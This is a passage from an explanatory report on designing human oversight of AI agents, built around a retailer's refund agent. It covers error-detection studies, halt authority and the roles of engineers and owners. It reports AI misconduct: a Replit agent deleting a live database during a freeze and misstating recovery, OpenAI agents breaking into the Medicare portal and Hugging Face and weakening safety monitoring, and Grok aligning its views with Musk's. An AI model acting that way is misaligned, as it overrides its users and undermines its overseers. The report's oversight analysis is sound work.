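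The formula also treats all steps alike. If an agent deletes a customer database at step three, a check at step thirteen comes too late, so Li and colleagues call for a separate check before any serious irreversible action. They leave open whether intermediate checks are worthwhile. The formula suits a single long job, such as having an agent reorganise two years of order records. It is little help with drift in the refund agent, whose conversations take a few steps each and mostly don't depend on one another. How many of those conversations to sample for drift is a statistical question like those worked through above.

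Organisations already supervise many of their agents closely. A study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before somebody intervened, and that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate them. An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a result in which two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability.

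### How often people catch an AI's mistakes

L* determines when to check, but a check helps only if the checker finds the error. For some years the best-known evidence on this came from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

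Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this comparison was exploratory and can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

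Both meta-analyses measure how well a person and an AI perform together, not how often the person spots an error. A pair can do worse than the AI alone because the person missed its mistakes or overruled its correct answers.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch errors in an AI coding agent's work. Each of 36 participants used the agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five.

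Laziness explains little of this. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check, but often the wrong thing, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to look over its own code. One defect relevant to the retailer was in code meant to keep a running total of a member's charges, which ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance that should have been zero and wasn't. In five cases across the tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed a defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

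Participants fixed far more of the defects that were easier to see, with 75% fixed in the billing task but 8% in another, so the 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose. Other studies still found similar or lower rates. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed twelve people an agent's finished work in three displays, and the participants caught between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers, depending on the display. When the researchers then built an improved interface, people found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed something. Many had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

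*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that in each of three real laboratory experiments, a human caught between 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of AI agents made. That share is low, but the human noticed results that made no physical sense, whereas the agents diagnosed problems from code and logs. A retailer's monitor can help in a similar way by asking whether anyone would really return eleven kettles in a month.

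These figures limit how much protection the spacing rule can offer. For a 100-step task with checks every 13 steps, Li and colleagues calculate that the risk of at least one check leaving an error in place is under 4% if each check corrects 99% of the errors that reach it. If each check corrected only 40%, the same formula would allow a risk of up to 94%, even with all eight checks done on schedule.

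Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that research has only begun to look at how people oversee AI in their actual work. A retailer would learn more by slipping conversations with known mistakes into the weekly fifty and counting how many the student finds.

### Automation bias and what reduces it

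People also judge differently once they have seen a machine's answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls its two forms omission and commission. A monitor makes an error of omission when they overlook a bad refund because no alarm went off, and an error of commission when they think a refund is wrong but accept it after seeing that the agent approved it.

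*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

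*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, found that wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, which is much lower than the mammogram percentages. Part of the gap arises because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, while the mammogram percentages cover only those in which it was wrong. Correct advice also corrected a mistaken judgement in 29 cases. Time pressure made the errors worse but no more frequent.

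Explanations of an AI system's outputs have so far been a disappointing safeguard against its errors. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

Having people commit to a judgement first looks more promising. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this on trainee teachers, who chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Some wrote down their own answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, and others saw the recommendation first. When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high for those who had answered first. When it was good, there was no significant difference, although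 the estimate slightly favoured seeing the recommendation first and the study was too small to rule out that answering first does modest harm. At the retailer, the student could look at the customer's message and the photograph, write down what refund is due, and only then check what the agent did.

Other prompts have weaker support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. They relied least on bad plans when the software first asked them about the plan's hidden assumptions. Their reliance was significantly lower than with a "what if" question, but not significantly lower than with no question. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so monitors' preferences are a poor guide to choosing an aid.

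The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. The retailer should expect the student to question few refunds if doing so means filling in a two-page form.

Including known mistakes in the weekly sample measures the student's detection rate, and it may also help here. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence at best. If the result holds up, a steady supply of small examples will help more than one training day a year with dramatic ones.

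### Drift or a new policy?

When the monitor reports in June that six in ten customers are getting store credit, that may be drift or a policy the objective owner chose. The monitor should determine which by comparing the agent's conduct with the specification in force when the agent acted, not by judging which policy is better.

An owner embarrassed by a chart may be tempted to claim that the behavior it shows was always intended. Under Li and colleagues' definition of drift, a policy signed in June can make July's refunds legitimate, but not April's. This rule works only if the owner cannot backdate a revision, so the monitor should keep a dated copy of every version of the policy.

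Sometimes the specification allows both cash and credit, but nobody decided how often to offer each. The monitor then has no standard to measure against and should report that the owner still has to decide. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and argue that responsibility lies in a different place for each. At the retailer, the owner may never have ranked cash above credit, the engineer may have left the ranking out of the agent's instructions, the agent may have departed from clear instructions, or the monitor may have had the figures since March without checking them. In their account, the same person sets the agenda and inspects the results, so responsibility for a failure of inspection falls to the person whose specification is under review.

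The monitor's standard can change too. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people change their idea of a correct result as they watched what the agent produced. One person had asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and decided that this was "probably good enough". A student who reads fifty conversations a week may likewise come to see store credit as normal by June because it appears so often. The retailer can test for this by having the student mark some of January's conversations again without seeing the old marks. If the new marks are more lenient, the agent's scores looked stable partly because the student's standard had loosened.

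## What makes the authority to halt a system real?

A monitor who notices a problem must also be able to stop the system. The retailer's organisation chart may show a monitor with authority to halt the refund agent, but that monitor may still be unable to halt it when refunds double on a Saturday night. Whether the monitor can do so depends on eight conditions, and the chart shows at most one of them.

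### Eight conditions

The monitor needs a switch that works. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a control of this kind for high-risk systems, but the only way to know whether it works is to use it. Ghanem asks for regular drills and a record of how long each halt took, because a halt that takes forty minutes is too late if the agent can do its damage in ten. A drill might also show that the switch stops the refund agent from making card payments but not from issuing store credit through a route an engineer added later.

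The switch must also be out of the agent's reach. An attacker who corrupts an AI model also corrupts every check that runs on it, so Ghanem regards a halt from outside as the only control that still works. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its own agents had in some cases weakened the company's safety monitoring.

Written authority settles who may halt the system. If the monitor's job description reads "oversees the refund agent", the monitor may think this includes stopping the agent, while the head of sales thinks it means only watching it. A better document names the monitor and a deputy for nights and holidays, and lets either of them stop the agent without asking permission.

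The authority to halt a system is real only if the monitor learns of a problem while there is still time to stop it. A monitor who gets the weekend's refund totals on Monday morning has no real authority on Saturday, even if the document grants it.

It also helps to agree on a trigger beforehand, because the monitor will otherwise have to win an argument during the emergency. The retailer can work one out from what each mistake would cost. Let C be the cost of stopping the agent for the weekend, H the loss if a faulty agent runs until Monday, and p the probability that the agent really is faulty. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

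p × H > C, or p > C / H

If a stop costs $2,000 in late refunds and lost goodwill, and a faulty agent would lose $20,000, the monitor should stop the agent whenever a fault is more than 10% likely. The monitor can use past alarms to estimate how large a jump in refunds must be for at least one in ten such jumps to come from a fault.

A monitor who follows that rule will often stop the system unnecessarily, and nine in ten stops made right at the threshold will be false alarms. The monitor therefore needs protection from reprisal. An employer who marks the monitor down for every false alarm in effect raises the threshold without telling anyone. The employer's treatment of the last employee who stopped something is better evidence of this protection than any policy.

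A system needs a safe state to stop in. If the switch cuts the refund agent off halfway through a case, the agent may have recorded a refund that it never paid. It is better if the agent can finish or cancel the open case and pass waiting customers to an employee. Ghanem describes an incident from 2025 in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database although its users had declared a freeze on changes. The order not to act had failed, but the damage was limited because the company could restore the data from a stored copy.

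Finally, the authority to halt a system requires a rule on who may restart it. If any engineer can restart it, the monitor cannot keep it halted.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). One operator sat in the driver's seat. On paper, she had full authority to halt the car, since she could take over by braking, steering or pushing down a red knob. Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to intervene in an emergency.

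The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the system to delay braking for one second at that point so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system didn't alert the operator.

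When that second had passed, the car could no longer avoid the woman without exceeding its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

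Uber told investigators that it had introduced the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The worry was sensible, but the delay left the operator as the main safeguard in the situations that allowed the least time to react. Uber also turned off Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and it had stopped putting a second operator in the car. Managers could have used footage from a camera in the car to check whether operators were watching the road, but the NTSB found that managers rarely did so. It also found that the division lacked both risk-assessment procedures and staff with backgrounds in safety management.

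The car travelled about 110 metres in those 5.6 seconds, more than twice the distance it needed to stop within its own braking limits. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. An operator who waited for the alert would have had a fifth of a second to react. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began to monitor operators' attention in real time, and let Volvo's safety systems work alongside its own.

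### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest human protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

The Uber operator fits this description only in part. The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, gave her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Arizona prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had control, because her brake worked, but she wasn't watching the road. Uber, however, had given one person a job at which attention predictably fades and had removed most of the safeguards that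 would have caught her lapse. One can hold her responsible for the lapse and still think too much of the blame fell on the person with the least say in how the test was run.

The student who reads fifty of the retailer's conversations a week would be a purer case. If the chart lists the student as "human oversight" and the agent then pays thousands of dollars to fraudsters, the manager can blame the student, who had no way to halt the agent and saw only about one conversation in forty.

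Baum and colleagues propose what they call strict moral answerability. The person who sets the terms on which an agent acts (the principal) must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because the principal had the earlier opportunity to take precautions. Answering means explaining one's reasons to the people affected, and need not involve punishment. Baum and colleagues consider the objection that the principal may have to answer for bad luck. Even so, under this rule the retailer's customers would go to the objective owner for an explanation before going to the student.

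### Limits for decisions too fast for a person

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve them. For these, Ghanem proposes that an accountable person set an "action envelope" in advance, which defines the actions the machine may take without waiting for approval and the limits on them. An action belongs in the envelope if the organisation can reverse it quickly enough to tolerate a mistake. People review these actions afterwards. Any other action needs prior approval, and the machine may not take it if there is no time to get that approval.

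Under this rule, a security system could block a suspicious internet address immediately if the block expires by itself. It could disconnect a live server without approval only if staff had already tested that the server would come back automatically. The retailer could have its payment system cut off the refund agent as soon as an hour's refunds pass $5,000, even if nobody is awake. An ordinary program can do this without sharing the AI model's blind spots. Somebody still has to choose the $5,000 limit and be accountable for it.

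Uber's engineers had also set limits in advance, but theirs held back the action that would have protected the pedestrian. Ghanem's rule is difficult to apply to hard braking, because a car behind may hit the one that brakes, which is also irreversible. Ghanem acknowledges that physical systems need separate treatment for this reason. Where neither choice is reversible, whoever sets the limits has to compare the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from waiting.

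### When an alarm sounds and nobody may roll back

Suppose refunds double on Saturday because an engineer installed a new version of the underlying model on Friday. The fix is to restore the old version, but the monitor is only allowed to stop the agent. The engineer on duty may change the software but may not reverse a release that the head of engineering approved, and the head of engineering is on a long flight. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) calls this an authority gap, in which an alarm fires but no role has the authority to roll the system back. The monitor can still halt the agent, but that would leave customers without refunds until Monday, and a monitor who knows this is more likely to wait.

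Rolling back the agent doesn't undo what others have done with its output. In one of Iyer's scenarios, a team restores an earlier model after an incident, but another team has already updated its records and sent messages based on the faulty model's output. Nobody has the job of correcting these. At the retailer, the old version might be running again by Sunday while customers whose accounts the agent closed on Friday night are still locked out. Iyer recommends giving someone explicit authority to repair these later effects, across departments if necessary.

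Iyer scored how well three kinds of team would detect, contain and escalate various failures. Teams built around AI agents had five poorly covered failures, and the other two kinds had none. Naming an owner for each of three neglected areas removed all five. But these results come from a model built on the assumption that agent teams lack those owners, and Iyer shows that the main finding disappears without it. Three senior engineering managers said they had seen almost all of the scenarios or thought them plausible. That makes the authority gap credible but doesn't show how common the gap is.

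### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information.

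The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a chronology based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
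| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI presumably had the technical means to stop its agent in June, but it found the breach only in a retrospective review that covered billions of runs. Better detection would have shortened the 54 days it took to find the breach, but not the next 29, when OpenAI had a record of the incident and had not told the agency. OpenAI then wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

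Services Australia had no power over OpenAI's agent. It could repair its own portal or take the portal offline, but only once it knew about the flaw. Its staff could still confirm the vulnerability on September 15, so another intruder could have used it at any time in the preceding three months. An organisation that runs agents on the open internet therefore needs a rule on which outside parties to warn and how soon.

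Australian officials were furious at the delay, Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response in its September 28 statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The delay may not have been an isolated lapse. According to unnamed sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, an OpenAI agent spent days breaking into Hugging Face, a technology company, and OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

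### Who may stop, and who may restart

Ghanem places the last-resort halt mainly with the accountable owner, who also owns the specification, though a supervisor can halt the system too. This has several advantages. Stopping a system can do harm, and the owner is well placed to judge how much harm. The owner also has to answer for any disaster, and so has a reason to prevent one. A head of sales can wear down a junior monitor, but not somebody senior enough to own the system. The owner can also stop a system for good, as OpenAI's leaders did when they shelved a model planned for release in October 2026. Ghanem requires the owner to be independent of the team that builds or operates the models, so the owner would not be judging their own engineering.

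Separation of duties favours giving the authority to halt to somebody with no stake in keeping the system running. In the refund example, the retailer as a whole should stop the agent when a fault is more than 10% likely. Suppose the owner feels the full $2,000 cost of a stop, because it reduces this month's sales, but only a quarter of the $20,000 loss, because the rest falls on other departments. The owner's threshold is then $2,000 / $5,000, or 40%. An honest owner could apply this higher threshold without noticing. An alarm may also mean that the specification, which the owner wrote, is bad.

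A monitor with no stake avoids both pressures, but may know too little about refunds to tell a fault from the usual rush after Christmas. Someone who loses nothing when the agent stops may also stop it too readily. Ghanem supports the owner's halt with a design argument and no experiment, and the case for a disinterested monitor is likewise an argument about incentives.

Stopping and restarting are separate powers, so the retailer can let many people stop the agent and few restart it. The monitor, the engineer on duty, the objective owner and the customer service staff might all be able to stop it, while a restart requires the engineer to explain the cause and both the owner and the monitor to agree. This prevents an eager owner from overriding a stop alone and a nervous employee from keeping the agent off indefinitely. Workplace-safety rules in the United States similarly require a worker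 who repairs a machine to lock its power off first, and normally only that worker may remove the lock.

When more people can stop a system, needless stops become more likely. If ten people can each stop the agent, and each does so needlessly on one day in a hundred, the chance of at least one needless stop on a given day is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%. The retailer might accept that for refunds, but a hospital could not accept it for a system that patients depend on from minute to minute. The hospital would do better to let many people switch the system to a slower or more closely supervised mode, and let only a few shut it down completely.

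Restarting deserves more care than stopping because it often involves other decisions. Ghanem reserves several of these for people with governance authority, including replacing a model, changing what it may do alone, disabling a control and signing off an incident. The retailer also needs deputies for the owner and the monitor. Otherwise, the agent could stay off for a fortnight while one of them is on holiday, and somebody might be tempted to bypass the rule. When the agent restarts, several hundred messages will be waiting, and nobody will know yet whether the repair has worked. For the first day, the retailer could lower the agent's refund limit from $200 to $50 and have an employee read far more of its conversations than usual.

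## What does the engineer answer for, and what happens when the engineer also sets the objectives?

The engineer answers for whether the system does what the specification requires, and the objective owner answers for whether the specification requires the right things. The refund agent's engineer can lower its limit from $200 to $50, or raise it to $500, in about a minute, whether or not the objective owner ordered the change. Engineers who change the limit on their own initiative probably think of it as a small technical adjustment, but they are also doing the objective owner's job.

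### From the specification to a working system

The engineer can implement a line of the specification by writing an instruction for the model or by building a limit into the surrounding software. The agent cannot cross such a limit, however the model interprets its instructions. Tests then show whether the instruction or limit works.

| Line in the specification | Instruction to the model | Limit in the software | Test |
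|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $200 need an employee | Pass larger refunds to staff | The payment system rejects any request that takes an order's total above $200 | One claim for $350, and two for $175 on the same order |
| Only an employee may close an account | Never close an account | The agent's login has no permission to close accounts | An engineer orders the agent to close a dummy account |
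| Be lenient with long-standing customers who have no photograph | Worked examples from the objective owner | None | Pairs of messages that differ only in the customer's history |

The last line has no limit in the software because an ordinary program cannot recognise leniency. The engineer should report this to the objective owner instead of quietly doing something easier. The owner might then narrow the rule to something software can check, such as one refund a year without a photograph for customers of five years or more. Or the owner might keep the rule, accept that it depends on the model's judgement, and ask the monitor to read more of those conversations.

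### A code freeze that existed only in words

Replit sells a coding agent to people who describe an app in plain language and let the agent write it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app this way when the agent deleted its production database, which held the live data. He lost records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Ghanem describes this incident, in which an order to freeze all changes failed. SaaStr says the agent received eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

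The warnings were only text for the model to read. Replit had given the app a single database for both experiments and live data, and the agent had permission to change it. SaaStr writes that nobody could have enforced a true freeze within Replit's architecture, and admits that the team had never considered that experiments and live data might share a database.

Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then wrongly told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. The agent also attributed the deletion to panic, which is weak evidence about the cause because its claim about recovery was wrong. The agent's permission to delete live data better explains how the deletion was possible.

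Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones to prevent a repeat "categorically", according to The Stack (2025). On August 1, Palmer (2025), Replit's head of developer relations, announced that the agent could now consult the company's documentation, which should help it answer questions about recovery correctly. Replit later released a planning mode, which Tessl describes as read-only, so that users can discuss a project with the agent without letting it change the code.

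Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. Lemkin had asked for much the same thing in his warnings, but the agent's permissions now enforce the rule even if the model does not follow a user's instructions.

Some of the risk remains. SaaStr doubts that planning mode can enforce a real freeze on code. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database also still reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but the user has to read the message carefully. If they have renamed a column and don't confirm the rename when Replit asks, Replit drops the data in that column.

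Lemkin set the objectives and watched the work, but he had no human engineer. Replit had built the platform, and the agent was writing the app. An engineer ordered to freeze everything would have had a duty to tell him that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin could then have copied the data elsewhere or stopped using the agent during the freeze.

### Settings that decide who gets a refund

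Suppose the retailer's engineer adds a program that scores how likely each claim is to be fraudulent, and the agent refuses every claim that scores above a cut-off. The specification doesn't mention a cut-off, so the engineer tries two on 1,000 past claims, 50 of which were fraudulent.

| | Strict cut-off | Lenient cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims refused | 40 | 25 |
| Fraudulent claims paid | 10 | 25 |
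| Honest customers refused | 60 | 10 |
| Total mistakes | 70 | 35 |

The engineer might well choose the lenient cut-off because it makes half as many mistakes. But that choice treats paying a fraudster and refusing an honest customer as equally bad, and the retailer may not agree. The strict cut-off stops 15 more frauds, which saves $900 if the average claim is $60, but it also turns away 50 more honest customers. The refunds withheld from those customers don't count as savings, because the retailer owes them. The strict cut-off is therefore worthwhile only if wronging an honest customer costs the retailer less than $900 / 50 = $18. The engineer can calculate that figure, but the objective owner has to decide whether an honest customer's goodwill is worth more.

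A reward measure, the score that engineers train or tune a system to raise, can hide the same sort of choice. If the engineer scores conversations by how quickly they end, a customer who gives up in disgust counts as a success. Defaults apply to everyone who doesn't choose otherwise. Replit's handling of an unconfirmed rename is a default that leaves the user to bear the consequences of inattention.

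The engineer can spot such a setting by asking whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about it. For example, they could disagree about the fraud cut-off, but are unlikely to disagree about which of two programs loads order records faster. When disagreement is possible, the engineer should send the objective owner two or three options with their consequences, as in the table, and record the owner's answer in the specification.

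An agent may have hundreds of settings, and an owner asked to approve every one would soon approve them without reading them. To decide which changes the owner needs to see, the retailer could use the hundred invented complaints it already sends the agent every month. The engineer would run the complaints before and after a change, and refer the change to the owner if more outcomes differ than when the unchanged agent answers the same complaints twice. This test would miss a change that affects only rare cases, so the engineer still has to ask the question about disagreement.

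### Who changed Grok's instructions

Many chatbots have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. An engineer can edit it in minutes without retraining the model. Elon Musk's company xAI uses one to steer Grok, a chatbot that replies publicly to people on Musk's social network, X.

In February 2025 users noticed a line in Grok's prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved, that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, and that the system was "working as it should" because users could see the prompt. The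 Decoder (2025) noted that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Even if Babuschkin's account is complete, one employee could decide alone what Grok told the public about the company's owner, and xAI relied on outsiders to notice.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began answering questions about baseball and video games with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, an allegation that Musk has repeated and the South African government denies. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its code review, in which colleagues check a change before it takes effect. So xAI required review, but its systems still let someone change the prompt without it, just as Replit's had let the agent act during a freeze.

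xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the employee or explain how the change had got past the review. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, suspected that someone had written the answer in deliberately and had blundered only by making it appear too often, as Newsday (2025) reported. Her evidence was that Grok kept making nearly identical points, whereas a chatbot's answers usually vary. If she is right, a more skilful edit could have lasted much longer.

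In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that a code update late on July 7 had revived old instructions it no longer meant to use, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The instructions were live for 16 hours. xAI's staff experimented with the text, including by removing parts of it, and traced the behaviour to three instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI concluded that they had led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread and to set aside its core values in order to engage users.

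"Keep it engaging" looks like advice on style, and an engineer could add it without realizing that it sets a priority. According to xAI, nobody decided in July to change Grok's purpose. A review of only the edits to the current prompt could have missed the change, because it came from a code update elsewhere in the system.

xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about political correctness was missing from the history of prompts that xAI had already published. The company updated that history by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish every new prompt automatically. The remedy from May had therefore left the public with an incomplete record of Grok's instructions.

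xAI's explanation also has a rival. Over the July 4 weekend the company had openly told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, written before xAI published its account, drew attention to that change. It isn't among the three instructions that xAI blamed, though both sets of instructions may have contributed.

On July 15 xAI described another fault, this one in Grok 4 (Willison, 2025). When users asked the model what it thought about a subject, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. By this account, Grok had treated Musk as an authority on what it should think, although no employee had instructed it to adopt his opinions.

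Other changes seem to have been deliberate. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its prompt. By July 11, xAI's edits had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, and some edits followed complaints from Musk. After Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates (WUSF, 2025). Grok still leaned left on social questions such as abortion, so editing the prompt gave xAI only partial control.

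If Musk ordered those edits, they were authorised, though they fit badly with his promise of political neutrality. The February edit also favoured him, but xAI says nobody had authorised it.

In November 2025 Grok began praising Musk extravagantly, and he blamed "adversarial prompting", which means wording questions to manipulate a model. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* notes that he did not explain how seemingly straightforward questions could be adversarial. His explanation attributes the behavior to people outside the company and leaves open whether anyone inside it had changed something.

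### What engineers see that owners cannot

Despite these cases, engineers can still help set objectives, because they often learn what an objective means in practice before anyone else does. xAI's staff had to run experiments to find out what "keep it engaging" did to Grok, and an executive would hardly have guessed it from reading the sentence. Lemkin wrote clear orders for a system whose most important feature he didn't know about. A head of sales who writes the refund specification alone will make similar mistakes, and testing may not reveal them. As Ghanem notes, an error in the specification passes every check of the finished product, because those checks rely on the specification being right.

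This is a strong argument for having engineers help write the specification and for hearing their objections later, but a much weaker one for letting them change it alone. The employee who edited Grok's prompt in February may sincerely have thought the change was an improvement, but a colleague could have pointed out how it would look for Grok to shield the company's owner from criticism.

A more difficult objection is that the separation can become a formality. If the objective owner understands so little that they sign whatever the engineer drafts, the engineer is still setting the objectives. This problem is less serious when the engineer can describe a choice by its results. That is easy for the fraud cut-off but harder for a prompt whose sentences affect one another in unexpected ways. For such a prompt, the engineer should show the owner some of the agent's replies from before and after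 the change, along with the new wording.

Engineers' warnings are also useless if nobody has to answer them. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that Musk expected the company to carry out safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted those directives. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state has since sued Musk and his companies over sexual images of real children that it says Grok made, and alleges that they ignored warnings from staff. No court has yet established either set of claims. If Kim's claims are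 true, a senior technical leader overrode objectives set above him while an engineer below him was trying to carry them out.

At the retailer, the engineer could send objections to the objective owner with a copy to the monitor, and the owner would have to reply in writing within a week. In an emergency, the engineer should be able to restore the last approved version of the agent's instructions without asking, since the owner has already agreed to it. It has to be the last approved version, not just any earlier one, because the instructions that xAI blamed in July were also old.

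### When nobody maintains the agent

An agent keeps running after its engineer leaves, but the services it depends on keep changing. On Replit, copying an app used to copy the address of its database too, so both apps used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026. Its documentation now directs people whose apps stopped working to repair instructions, but these are little use to a business whose only engineer had already left.

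People will probably notice if a vendor's update stops the agent working, but they can more easily miss one that only changes how it behaves. Constantin (2026) reported in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that Musk said in October 2026 that a product called Grok Bot would use other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, depending on which was most likely to give the best outcome. A product can keep its name while the model behind it changes, along with whatever objectives that model's developer trained into it. If the retailer's vendor did this, the refund agent might start refusing more claims even though nobody at the retailer had changed its instructions.

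The engineer can guard against this by staying on a fixed version of the model for as long as the vendor allows. Before moving to a new version, the engineer should send it the hundred invented complaints and compare its refunds with the old version's. If the new version is clearly stricter or more generous, the objective owner has to decide whether to accept that.
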